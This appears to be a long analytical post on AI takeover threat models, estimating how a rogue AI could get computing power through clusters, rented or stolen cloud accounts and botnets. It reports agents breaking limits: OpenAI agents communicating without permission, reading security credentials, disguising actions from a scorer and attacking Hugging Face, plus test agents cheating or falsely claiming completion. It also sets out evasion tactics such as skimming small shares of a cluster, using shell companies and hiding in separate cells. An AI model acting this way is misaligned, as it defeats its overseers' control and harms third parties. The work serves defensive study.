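The best estimates add up to about 6.1 million, less than 40 percent of the hardware then running. An AI that controlled everything OpenAI used would have had about 11 percent. That would have made it a formidable opponent, but people would still have controlled most of the chips.

The share of AI computing power held by a few companies could grow quickly. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. An AI that controlled both companies' chips would then have most of the world's AI computing power. The illustration isn't a forecast, since spending on AI hardware is already approaching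 $1 trillion a year and may not keep growing so fast.

Individual sites have grown faster than the total. The computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1, also in Memphis, was the largest in February 2025, with 200,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 had more than five times as many by the summer of 2026.

Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has overtaken Colossus 2 in electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Amazon site's capacity at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 and 824 for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 has newer chips than some of its rivals, however, and remained the largest by computing power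 in a November report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The report estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power, or about 78,000 H100-equivalents.

Taking over a data center may not give an AI one enormous machine. Epoch AI usually counts buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center, even if no network connects them. SpaceXAI built Colossus 2 in stages, starting with a cluster of about 110,000 processors and then adding another of the same size. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use some of the site's chips, so an AI that broke into one customer's systems might get only part of the site.

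### Matching a cluster with household devices

The table uses the earlier rates of 50,000 TV boxes, 65 office laptops or 9 gaming PCs per H100.

| Device | Number needed to match Colossus 1 in February 2025 | Number needed to match Colossus 2 in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TV box | 10 billion | 56 billion |
| Office laptop with 32 GB of memory | 13 million | 72 million |
| Gaming PC with a 24 GB card | 1.8 million | 10 million |

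An AI could never hijack 56 billion TV boxes, about seven for every person on Earth. But if three or four gaming cards can match an H100 when handling many requests at once, about four million gaming PCs might be enough. That number is less reassuring because criminals have already hijacked that many Android TV devices, though PCs are harder to break into.

However, these comparisons count only the tokens the machines could produce with Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, which fits on one gaming card. Ten million PCs could produce about as much text from that model as Colossus 2. The PCs would do much worse at running a model too big for one card, and even worse at training a large successor. An AI that needed a model that large would be much better off with even a small part of a cluster.

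### Owners, bills and a power switch

A cluster would be hard for an AI to keep because someone else owns it. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year, or about $41 million a day, for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If an AI took all of this capacity, Anthropic's customers would stop getting answers and Anthropic would investigate. SpaceXAI could then cut the power.

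An AI could avoid this by taking less. One percent of Colossus 2 is about 11,000 H100-equivalents, which matches the computing power of 100,000 gaming PCs or more than 550 million TV boxes. Engineers might blame a loss of that size on faulty chips or inefficient software. An AI might also take capacity more easily from research than from inference, since no customer is waiting for experimental results.

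Bills are even less of an obstacle if the developer pays them willingly. For example, OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky responds to the objection that people could cut the power. He argues that AIs working undetected on a company's servers would use the time to set up a headquarters elsewhere. They would recruit people through persuasion, threats or promises, and these people would buy property and rent servers under their own names, so the authorities would see an ordinary business. Later, the headquarters might become so dangerous that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with some small countries.

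This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks a power switch makes an AI harmless. But if the AIs first need human allies and a second site, controlling the original cluster isn't enough for a takeover. The value of that control depends on how much they can do there before then.

Copies of an AI running on a few GPU clusters might do a lot in a short time. A million copies running for one day would do more than 2,700 years of continuous work, but they could not complete a 2,700-year project in a day unless they could divide it into independent pieces. They could search a huge amount of software for security holes, because each copy could examine a different part. Extra copies would help much less in a biology laboratory, where experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

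### What if one gaming card is enough?

The most serious objection to the data-center view may be that future AI could run on ordinary computers. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that "a retail gaming GPU will probably be plenty" to run an AI with human-level ability at human speed. If he is right, an AI wouldn't need a data center to run a copy of itself as capable as a person.

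Byrnes uses the human brain as an upper limit because he thinks a well-designed AI shouldn't need more computation than a brain. He estimates that signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between its cells, at most about 10^14 times per second. An Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card can perform nearly as many operations per second, about 8 × 10^13. He also estimates that the brain has learned at most about 100 billion bits of information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which is about half of the card's memory.

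Commenters on Byrnes's post thought he had underestimated the hardware an AI would need. One pointed out that an RTX 4090 reaches its top speed only on certain kinds of calculation. For a network with as many connections as the brain, the card would be limited by how fast it could read its memory, and the AI would need about 100 cards. Another, a computer engineer, calculated that storing every connection would take 68 terabytes and 960 A100s.

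Byrnes replied that programmers wouldn't have to copy every connection in the brain, because the brain may use a thousand synapses to store something that a computer could store once. He also thought that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, did at least as much thinking per operation as the brain does. Nobody can settle this dispute without building such an AI. But even 960 A100s are a tiny fraction of Colossus 2, so on any of these estimates an AI could run one human-level copy without a large cluster.

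The estimate describes what an AI would need once researchers had made it efficient. The first human-level AI might be inefficient and run only in data centers, so it would need to control or rent that hardware at first, even if later versions could run on PCs. Byrnes's original estimate also left out most of the computing needed for training. He has since said he expects one gaming card to be enough for that too, because he thinks human-level AI will learn more like the brain than today's language models do. If so, an AI could train its successor on a home PC, which would remove the strongest reason for needing a cluster.

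The owner of a cluster could still run more AIs than a botnet could. If one gaming PC could run one human-level copy, a botnet of a million PCs could run a million copies, but Colossus 2 could run about ten million. People who controlled the data centers could therefore use far more AIs for defense than the botnet could use for attack. Karnofsky doubts that this would help if the defenders' AIs were misaligned too, since they might cooperate with the attackers.

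Karnofsky assumes that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second, which is also Byrnes's upper limit. If that number is roughly right, clusters could host an enormous workforce, but a botnet of gaming PCs could host a large one too. If the true number is 100 times higher, home PCs are nearly useless for running human-level AI, but Colossus 2 could run only 220,000 copies instead of 22 million. A comparison of clusters and botnets therefore has to assume the same computing power per copy for both.

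## Could an AI obtain data-center power in small pieces?

An AI that couldn't capture a cluster might still rent part of one. Cloud companies rent out servers with H100s by the hour, and a customer often needs little more than an account and a way to pay. An AI could open accounts under false names, pay people to open them, or break into other people's accounts. The chips would be in ordinary data centers, perhaps in the same building, but the cloud company would see many small customers with no obvious connection.

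A piece could be as small as one server. Cloud companies commonly rent H100 chips in servers of eight, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. GLM-5.2 needs about 370 gigabytes when compressed, so one server could run it. An AI of that size wouldn't need fast links between its cloud accounts, because a server rented through each account could run the whole model. If a cloud company closed one account, the copies on the others would keep running, as they do in Ånestrand's rogue-replication scenario.

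### METR's analysis of rogue replication

METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do without human help, examined this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). It describes how AI agents that no person or organization controls could multiply. First, a capable model gets out, for instance because someone steals or publishes its weights. Agents running the model then earn money and spend it on hardware for more copies. If they keep evading attempts to shut them down, they may eventually become numerous enough to do serious harm.

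For income, METR used the example of business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send money to the wrong account. It calculated that agents with 5 percent of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The work suits a language model because much of it is writing plausible emails. But the 5 percent share is an assumption, and to reach it the agents would have to take business from experienced fraudsters, who can use AI too. The agents would also need bank accounts to receive the money.

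An AI also has no legal identity, which is a problem when a seller of computing power asks for proof of who the buyer is (a know-your-customer check). METR thought that agents could probably get past basic checks by using shell companies. They might also buy gaming cards from ordinary shops, where controls are weak. METR estimated that such cards made up about 10 percent of the computing power then available for inference, but agents would get only part of that because gamers already own most of the cards.

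To avoid being shut down, the agents could divide their hardware into many small, hidden clusters. After speaking to experts, METR concluded that agents that competently used known methods of staying anonymous could probably hide most of these clusters.

METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because agents that could get past any single obstacle might still fail to get past all of them. If they had a 70 percent chance of completing each of four stages, they would complete all four only 24 percent of the time. But many groups of agents might try, and METR's argument requires only one of them to succeed.

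METR nonetheless gave the threat a lower priority than others. By late 2025, according to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR wanted to assess the overall near-term risk of people losing control of frontier AI, and was also studying how far AI could automate AI research and how well automated monitoring of AI works. More recently, it has investigated whether AIs could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies (80,000 Hours, *Landmark new METR report*). An AI that did this would run without permission on its developer's own chips, so it would have excellent hardware immediately, without having to earn money or deceive a cloud company.

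That report also gives a reason an AI might want more computing power. METR's agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, in ways that METR thought people would not consider. An agent that will do almost anything to appear successful might take extra chips to finish its work, even if it had no plan to escape.

The practical obstacles have shrunk since 2024. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a large model on an unfamiliar server far more reliably than Opus 4 had nine months earlier. An AI that rents a server has an easier job than the models in these tests, because it doesn't have to break in first.

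### What a monthly income would rent

The rental price of an H100 varies with the provider, the length of the contract and demand. At an assumed $3 an hour, one H100 costs about $2,190 a month. Forty of them, the equivalent of Anthropic's hypothetical botnet of two million TV boxes, would cost about $88,000 a month. The monthly cost would be $58,000 at $2 an hour and $175,000 at $6.

| Monthly income, all spent on rent | H100s at $3 an hour | TV boxes needed to match them |
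|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 4.6 | 230,000 |
| $88,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| $1 million | 460 | 23 million |
| $17 million, or about $200 million a year | 7,600 | 380 million |

An AI would therefore need only a modest criminal income to rent more computing power than one of the largest botnets could supply. Criminals used SocksEscort to steal about $1 million in cryptocurrency, enough to rent 40 H100s for 11 months.

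At the same prices, an AI that ran a model on a hijacked TV box would save about 4 cents a month in computer rental. An office laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory would save it about $34 a month, and a gaming PC with a 24-gigabyte graphics card about $240. An AI with even a little money would have little reason to hijack TV boxes for their computing power, though it might still use them to hide its location.

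The AI also has to keep earning money. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), Segerie, then at a French AI safety center, argues that if a GPU costs $1 an hour and an AI can steadily earn $1 an hour with it, the AI can pay for itself indefinitely. If it earns more, it can pay for further copies, which do the same, and the population grows exponentially. Segerie expects the growth to level off eventually, but he thinks the AIs might still be hard to get rid of, like an endemic virus.

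A server with eight H100s costs $24 an hour at the price assumed above. If it could run 50 agents at once, each would have to earn about 48 cents an hour to cover that. That looks easy for an agent that can do an office worker's job.

However, a commenter on Segerie's post pointed out that companies would put the same kinds of agent to work legally. Competition between these companies would lower the price of AI work, or raise the price of chips, until most of the profit was gone. A rogue AI would then have to match their prices while also paying for false identities and replacing lost servers. This is a good objection to the idea that rogue AIs would support themselves through honest work. It is a weaker objection to the idea that they would use fraud, because law-abiding companies don't compete there. Perhaps this is why METR's example is a crime.

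### Obtaining servers and keeping them

The RepliBench tests, published in 2025, give some evidence of whether an AI could handle the practical steps of obtaining computing power this way. Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven frontier models tasks such as sending a bitcoin payment and opening a cloud account, with simulated confirmation messages by email and text for the account. For safety, the models worked in a closed environment, mostly with imitations of cloud companies and payment services.

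The models were good at obtaining computing power. They could navigate a cloud company's website, choose a suitably sized server and handle cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a know-your-customer check that required a photograph of a face and a matching identity document, often producing crude drawings of a card. Black and colleagues expected later models to do much better because image generators had improved since the tests.

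The models also struggled to set up copies of themselves that would keep running, and to get weights past realistic defenses. An AI with these abilities might rent a server from a company that did few checks on its customers, but then fail to stay running because its software crashed or it had no working copy elsewhere.

The best model had a more than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions. Allowing ten attempts is lenient, because if the attempts are independent, a model with only about a 7 percent chance of success on each has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

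The allowance of ten attempts is reasonable for renting servers, because an AI rejected by nine cloud companies can still rent from a tenth. It is less suitable for staying hidden, because an AI that is detected on its first attempt may not get nine more. The scores therefore probably overstate the models' ability at the skills they found hardest.

Other features of the tests could make the models look less capable than they are. Some models did nothing and claimed to have finished the task, and some noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. Others skipped steps that seemed unethical. A misaligned AI trying to replicate might not hold back like this.

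Black and colleagues designed RepliBench mainly to show when a model is unable to replicate. If a model can't do all the component tasks, it probably can't replicate. They don't claim that a model that passes every test separately can replicate, since it might still fail to combine the skills in the real world.

Later models did much better. Air and colleagues cite a rise from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, which covers 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The 11 include tasks about obtaining computers and tasks about keeping access to them. But an average can hide a persistent weakness, since an AI that is excellent at renting servers and poor at keeping them might score the same as one that is fairly good at both. In December 2025, AISI still thought that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions, though more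 capable models have come out since.

### The trade in stolen AI accounts

Criminals already obtain data-center power by using other people's accounts, often with passwords or keys copied from an infected computer. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), by the cloud security company Sysdig, describes thieves who use such credentials to run AI models at the account owner's expense. Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" for this practice.

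Sysdig first calculated that a thief could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day by using Anthropic's Claude 2 models. In September 2024 it estimated more than $100,000 a day for newer, more expensive models such as Claude 3 Opus. Both estimates assume heavy use, and a typical theft may cost far less. But Sysdig (2024) also reported that one victim faced a $30,000 bill after three hours.

At $3 an hour each, $100,000 a day would rent about 1,400 H100s. But a thief who runs up that bill by using a model doesn't control that many, because the price includes the developer's profit and the cost of creating the model.

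Sysdig monitored thieves' use of Amazon's service for running AI models over several months in 2024 and recorded more than 85,000 requests. About 61,000 came in three hours on 11 July, nearly six a second, and another 15,000 came on 24 July. About 95 percent of the prompts Sysdig examined were for role-play, much of it sexual. One user was a student in Russia working on a university project about chatbots. Sanctions had cut Russians off from many Western services. There is a market for stolen accounts among people who can't or won't pay for their own.

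A misaligned AI could buy from the same market. The Russian student's example suggests that a buyer needs little skill, since someone else can steal the account and set up the connection. But the customers in Sysdig's sample wanted entertainment or help with homework, and none were trying to keep an AI running for months, so their activity shows only that the access is for sale.

What the AI could do with an account it bought depends on the type of account. With an account for a hosted model, the AI can send questions to that model but can't install its own weights. A general cloud account may let it start servers and put whatever it likes on them. In one attack mentioned in Sysdig's October 2024 report, thieves launched more than 500 machines in 20 seconds to mine cryptocurrency. Those machines may not have had good GPUs, and cloud companies often limit how many GPUs a customer can start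 without approval.

Access to a model would be enough only if the misaligned AI were itself a commercial model. It could then use a stolen account to run more copies of itself without taking the weights, and would only have to give each copy its instructions and notes. But the copies would run on servers chosen by the developer or its cloud partner, which could block the account or withdraw the model.

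### How long does stolen access last?

The 2024 evidence doesn't show how long thieves typically keep access through stolen credentials. Sysdig saw many internet addresses use a single set of credentials over the period it studied, but it was watching the thieves to learn about them, while an ordinary customer would want them out as soon as possible. The theft that left a victim with a $30,000 bill was probably much shorter.

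Thieves have tried to make their access last longer. Sysdig saw some check whether an account recorded prompts and answers, and avoid the account if it did. Others later turned the recording off. Amazon's separate activity log still showed which model someone was using, but not what they were using it for.

An AI could also spend less by renting one eight-GPU server through each of five stolen accounts, which would give it 40 H100s. Each account's owner would pay an extra $576 a day, or about $17,500 a month. A small business would surely notice this. A company that already spends millions of dollars a month on AI might take weeks to find the extra server, especially if several of its teams rented their own servers.

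This makes stolen accounts more useful for getting started than for growing. An AI could use them for a few days to earn money, then move to servers it paid for. Paying customers attract less suspicion, and there is no other account owner to notice unexpected charges.

### Could the world cut off the supply of GPUs?

Segerie argues that once an AI can support itself financially and adapt to avoid shutdown, removing it would cost too much. Even if people restarted every cloud company's machines, a copy might still be dormant on a home computer. His post started a long debate on the forum LessWrong about whether this would matter.

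One commenter on the post argued that rogue AIs would live at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off people's attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as quickly as the leading AI companies with far fewer chips. Once they were spending large sums, they would also have to fool the police. The commenter was more worried about the millions of AIs that people would deploy deliberately, including in sensitive jobs such as AI research.

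The same commenter thought it would be hard to prevent crime but fairly easy to stop AIs from paying for computing power. Others disagreed. One had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before without any identity check. Those 24 chips would match about 1.2 million TV boxes.

In the most detailed reply, AIs would recruit people to buy graphics cards in shops or to set up fake AI startups. If the United States and its allies introduced strict controls, the AIs could buy hardware in countries without them. They could keep the hardware in rented offices and divide themselves into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate security, so that discovering one wouldn't expose the rest. None of this seemed to require superhuman ability.

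The person making this argument claimed only that AIs of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely. They thought that governments could probably cut rogue AIs off from most of the GPU supply, and that the AIs' position would get worse as people handled new chips more carefully. They didn't claim that rogue AIs could get even 5 percent of the world's GPUs, or that these skills would be enough for a takeover.

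A critic and a defender of the concern about rogue AIs both accept that people could keep the rogue population small, but they disagree about how much a small population matters. The critic compared worrying about rogue AIs to worrying about North Korea's weapons program while the United States and China race to build something far more destructive. The defender answered that rogue AIs could matter a great deal if the leading companies slowed down, because the AIs would not slow down. The critic thought that a world able to agree on a slowdown could also restrict the AIs' access to chips.

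Some models are too large for one server. A commenter estimated how well a model with about 10 trillion weights, more than 13 times as many as GLM-5.2, would run across 20 servers with eight H100s each. With links of one gigabyte per second, each server would use roughly 20 to 25 percent of its computing power. The commenter warned that the calculation was hasty and that some models would do worse. If the estimate is about right, an AI could run a very large model on servers in different places, but most of the computing power it paid for would go unused. At $3 per chip-hour, the 160 chips would cost about $350,000 a month.

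Money may limit the AIs more than identity checks do. Five percent of the hardware running at the end of 2025 was about 800,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost $21 billion a year to rent at the same price. METR's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars would rent between about 7,600 H100s (for $200 million) and 34,000 (for $900 million) for a year. Even 34,000 is only about 3 percent of what Anthropic was using, so Anthropic could have done the AIs' year of computing in 11 days if it had stopped all its other work.

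## Which is harder to detect, and which is harder to end?

An AI might accept slow household devices or a few rented chips if they were safer to hold than a cluster. That depends on how likely the AI is to be discovered and how easily it could then be removed. Millions of hijacked devices are hard to keep secret but also hard to clean up. A cluster is easier to occupy without being noticed, but its owner can take it back quickly after realizing what has happened.

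### The odds of staying unnoticed

Suppose each machine an AI takes over has a chance q of exposing it within a year. For example, the owner might complain about a slow connection, and a technician might investigate. If the machines are independent, the chance that none of n machines exposes the AI is (1 − q)^n.

If each device has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the AI (q) and there are 2 million devices (n), the AI's chance of staying hidden is about 2 in a billion. On average, 20 of the devices would expose it. If people had a 5 percent chance each month of discovering an AI in one cluster, it would stay hidden for a year with probability 0.95^12, or 54 percent. To match that, each device in the botnet could have only about a 1 in 3 million chance of exposing the AI.

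These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the number of machines and on how long the AI needs. At the same q, the botnet would have a 68 percent chance of staying unnoticed for a week and a 19 percent chance for a month. A botnet of 350 gaming PCs, which could match the computing power of two million TV boxes, would have a 99.7 percent chance of staying unnoticed for a year, or 70 percent if each PC were 100 times as likely to expose the AI. An AI that held three clusters, each with a 5 percent monthly chance of discovery, would have a 16 percent chance of keeping all three secret for a year.

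The formula also assumes that each machine's chance of exposing the AI is independent of the others', which is false for two million boxes of the same model running the same malware. If there were a 50 percent chance that nobody's tools could detect the malware on any of them, the botnet would stay secret about half the time instead of almost never.

The monthly chance of discovery for a cluster could change too. An AI that gained access to the monitoring systems might lower it. If the chance started at 5 percent and halved every month, the AI would have a 90 percent chance of staying hidden for a year. If the AI used more of the cluster each month, the chance of discovery would rise instead.

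### How long did OpenAI's agents go unrecognized?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence about detection inside a developer's own data centers. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests, but about 1,200 of them communicated without permission between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR. Another investigator, Ajeya Cotra (2026), writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

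The activity began much earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the date of the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents | No known response |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw this and some of the messages |
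| 27 June | Used their message board to move through the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal service | OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed its evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the activity on its servers and disclosed it on 16 July |
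| 13–19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |

On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, 69 days after the first message and about eight weeks after its staff first saw something wrong. The people who handled the security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Discovery in a cluster therefore has to mean that somebody notices the activity, understands it and reaches someone who can stop it.

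Hugging Face publicly reported the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. An outside company would not have this chance to notice an AI that stayed inside its developer's data centers and attacked nobody else. But OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from suspicious activity on its own systems, so OpenAI might have caught the agents even without an outside victim.

These agents also hid their actions poorly, and Cotra writes that they were "not trying very hard to be sneaky". About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators studied contained disguised actions, but the disguises were fairly obvious and mainly meant to fool an automated scorer. She thinks the agents could easily have tried to fool human investigators instead.

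With a 5 percent monthly chance of discovery, people would find an AI within 69 days only about 11 percent of the time. Five percent may therefore be too low for agents this noisy. If 69 days were the typical time to discovery, the monthly chance would be about 26 percent, and an AI would have less than a 3 percent chance of staying hidden for a year.

One incident can't establish the true rate of such incidents, particularly because people can't count the ones they never discover. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* raises the question of how often similar things have happened without the public knowing.

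The same agents also used other people's computing in the cloud. On 9 July, one of them took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a company that rents out computing for AI, and kept it as a base for later attacks. The agents also used accounts on four other services, using one to relay traffic and another to store data. OpenAI found these four accounts by reviewing what its models had done, working backwards from an attack it already knew about, and described them in an update on 28 July (OpenAI, 2026). An AI that used a few cloud accounts quietly and did nothing to prompt such a review might keep them for longer.

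### Taking a cluster back

An AI discovered in a cluster can lose all the chips at once, because the owner can stop its programs or cut the power, while discovering an infected TV box removes at most that one box from its control. Once OpenAI understood what its agents were doing, it stopped the evaluation runs. It later deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible, which it had never intended to release.

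The clean-up in early July was much less successful. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and removed their access, but then restarted evaluations with the same model. Erasing the messages had not removed whatever led the agents to communicate, and they had a message board again by 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding.

A more careful AI could also make the later clean-up fail. According to Axios, the agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. Cotra describes how a hidden group of agents with such access could weaken the systems meant to detect it, bring newer models into the group, and gain more control as the company gave more of its work to AI. Cutting the power would still work physically, but nobody would have a reason to do it until they recognized the problem, and by then governments might depend on the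 same systems.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how close AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were to this position. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small deployments without permission but could not make those deployments highly robust against attempts to find and remove them. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially in the following months. The July incident fits the assessment fairly well, since the agents survived a partial clean-up but not a deliberate effort to stop them.

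Cotra expects agents to be able to maintain a hidden deployment within about six months of the incident. If she is right, a cluster will become harder to take back because the AI will be better at secrecy and at weakening its owner's controls, but its hardware will all still be in places that people can shut down.

### Botnets that survived discovery

Researchers at Lumen, an internet infrastructure company, found the first traces of the Kimwolf botnet in early October 2025 but did not yet know what they were. By mid-October, the botnet had about 800,000 devices, according to Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru*. Over four months, Lumen blocked more than 550 servers that criminals used to control Kimwolf and a related botnet, Aisuru. The criminals usually had replacements running within hours.

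In January 2026, the security company Synthient published the weakness that had let Kimwolf spread quickly. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets copied its approach and competed for the same devices. In March, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, which together had more than three million devices. The authorities targeted the botnets' domains and servers, and the people suspected of running them. This can stop criminals from giving orders to the devices, but it does not repair them.

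A botnet that runs its own AI might not need a central server to give it orders, which could make it harder to shut down. Criminals had operated the Sality botnet since at least 2003, and authorities and CrowdStrike disrupted it only at the end of August 2026. Its infected computers passed messages directly to each other, so defenders had no central server to seize. CrowdStrike called it the most complex botnet takeover it had ever carried out (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

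Sality lasted more than 20 years, but CrowdStrike cut off only slightly more than 15,000 computers when it took the botnet over, so a botnet can last a long time without being powerful. CrowdStrike did this without visiting each computer, by using the botnet's own message system against it. AI copies that shared work over the internet would also need some way to find each other, which defenders might exploit. Copies that worked alone would avoid this weakness but could not combine their computing power.

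### Growth against clean-up

A botnet grows only if it infects machines faster than they are cleaned up. Anthropic's researchers expected an AI replicator to take days to double, and NDTV reports that they suggested a defense based on experience with the Mirai botnet. When internet providers quarantined infected homes, 92 percent of infections were gone in 14 days, compared with 74 percent when nobody notified the customers.

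The figures come from an experiment in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), run with a European internet provider that had several million customers. When the provider learned that a customer had a Mirai infection, the researchers randomly assigned that customer to one of three groups. The provider restricted 40 customers to 41 approved websites and showed them instructions for fixing the problem. It sent another 40 the instructions by email only, and it left the remaining 43 alone for two weeks.

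If infections disappear at a steady rate, the share removed in 14 days gives a half-life. This is 14 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.08), or about 3.8 days, if 8 percent remain, and about 7.2 days if 26 percent remain. The table compares these half-lives with the growth of a replicator that would double every five days if nobody removed it. The last row comes from a separate group of 62 business customers whom the provider did not notify.

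| Response to infection | Removed in 14 days | Half-life | A replicator with a five-day doubling time would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 92% | 3.8 days | Halve every 17 days |
| Email only | 77% | 6.6 days | Double every 21 days |
| None, home customers | 74% | 7.2 days | Double every 16 days |
| None, business customers | 58% | 11.2 days | Double every 9 days |

On these figures, a botnet would slowly die out with quarantine and slowly grow without it, but the margin is small. People would have to remove 86 percent of infections within 14 days to hold a five-day replicator steady. If three more of the 40 quarantined customers had stayed infected, the removal rate would have been just below that.

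Quarantine also works only on infections that providers know about. The provider relied on an outside list, which on a typical day contained only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see by other means. If 92 percent of quarantined infections and 74 percent of the others disappeared within 14 days, providers would need to quarantine about 65 percent of all infections for 86 percent of the total to disappear in that time. They would also have to do this in many places at once, since Çetin and colleagues saw Mirai-infected addresses in more than 21,000 networks and 232 countries and territories.

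Removal wasn't steady, however. Many infections ended very early, while a minority lasted much longer. Half the infections in the quarantine group ended within 26 hours, and half of those in the group that received no notice ended within 66 hours. At a steady rate, this would have taken 3.8 and 7.2 days, respectively.

Anthropic estimates that setting up a model on TV boxes would take 28 to 150 hours, so early removal might end many infections before the new copy had started working. But the 26 hours began when the provider learned of the infection, so an AI that avoided attention at first would have more time.

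The long-lasting minority could still keep a botnet growing. Suppose that 92 percent of new copies disappear before they can spread and the other 8 percent stay forever. If each permanent copy makes one new copy every five days, every 100 permanent copies add eight more in that time, and the botnet doubles in about 45 days despite the quarantine. Real infections were less persistent. In an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, about 12 percent remained infected after 14 days, but only five customers showed any sign of infection in the next five months.

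### Would an AI be as easy to clean up as Mirai?

Mirai is unusually easy to remove because restarting a device normally stops it. The researchers infected seven devices in a laboratory, and after a restart the malware was no longer running on any of them. Restarts probably explain many of the removals among customers who received no notice. Çetin and colleagues warned that removal rates would change if attackers found ways for the malware to survive a restart. An AI replicator that survived restarts could last considerably longer, even if it spread no faster.

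A restart left the original weakness in place, so Mirai reinfected most of the devices in the laboratory within an hour, and a router in less than two minutes on average. Yet few of the real customers' devices were reinfected. Some customers had disconnected devices or changed passwords, but this can't explain the low rate among those who didn't know they had a problem. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation, so it's risky to assume that reinfection would be as rare with another kind of malware.

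If a model is split across 15 TV boxes and needs all of them, and each box has a half-life of 7.2 days, half of such groups would lose a box within about 12 hours, or about six hours with quarantine. The AI would spend much of its time replacing lost boxes instead of making new copies. Tom's Hardware says the traffic between the boxes would also be very easy to detect, which would help internet providers decide whom to quarantine.

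A smaller model that fits on one device avoids this problem, and so does one that runs on a gaming PC. But automatic security updates would probably make PCs easier to clean up than off-brand TV boxes.

Even so, people might not be able to remove every copy. Individual Mirai infections were often short, but new ones kept replacing them. Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) found in *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?* that Mirai's variants were still among the dominant kinds of malware on connected devices years after the first attacks. Anthropic's researchers advised people to prepare for a world in which AI replicators "are here to stay".

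### Using a cluster's secrecy to escape it

An AI could use its time inside a cluster to start a botnet that would outlast its access. Suppose OpenAI's agents had placed one working replicator on a household device on 12 May, the day of their first message. If it had doubled every five days and nobody had removed any copies, there could have been about 14,000 by 20 July. If copies were removed at the rate for home customers who received no notice, there would have been about 19. With quarantine, the replicator would probably have died out.

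An AI with a cluster could start with more than one copy. If it had placed 1,000 on the first day, the same calculation would give about 19,000 copies by 20 July without quarantine.

How much this would matter depends on where the copies ran. If each needed 15 TV boxes, all 19,000 copies together would have the computing power of about six H100s, even if no group lost a box. If each ran on its own gaming PC, they would have the power of about 2,000 H100s. In either case, none of them would be the larger model that planned the escape.

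## Where should defenders put their monitoring?

An AI spread across millions of household devices would be hard to remove, while an AI in a cluster would be harder to detect than to remove. Defenders who worry most about household devices should therefore fund faster cleanup and better-built products, and those who worry about clusters should fund people who understand what is running in them. Against an AI on rented servers, the best defense is for cloud companies to know who their customers are.

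### Homes, devices and updates

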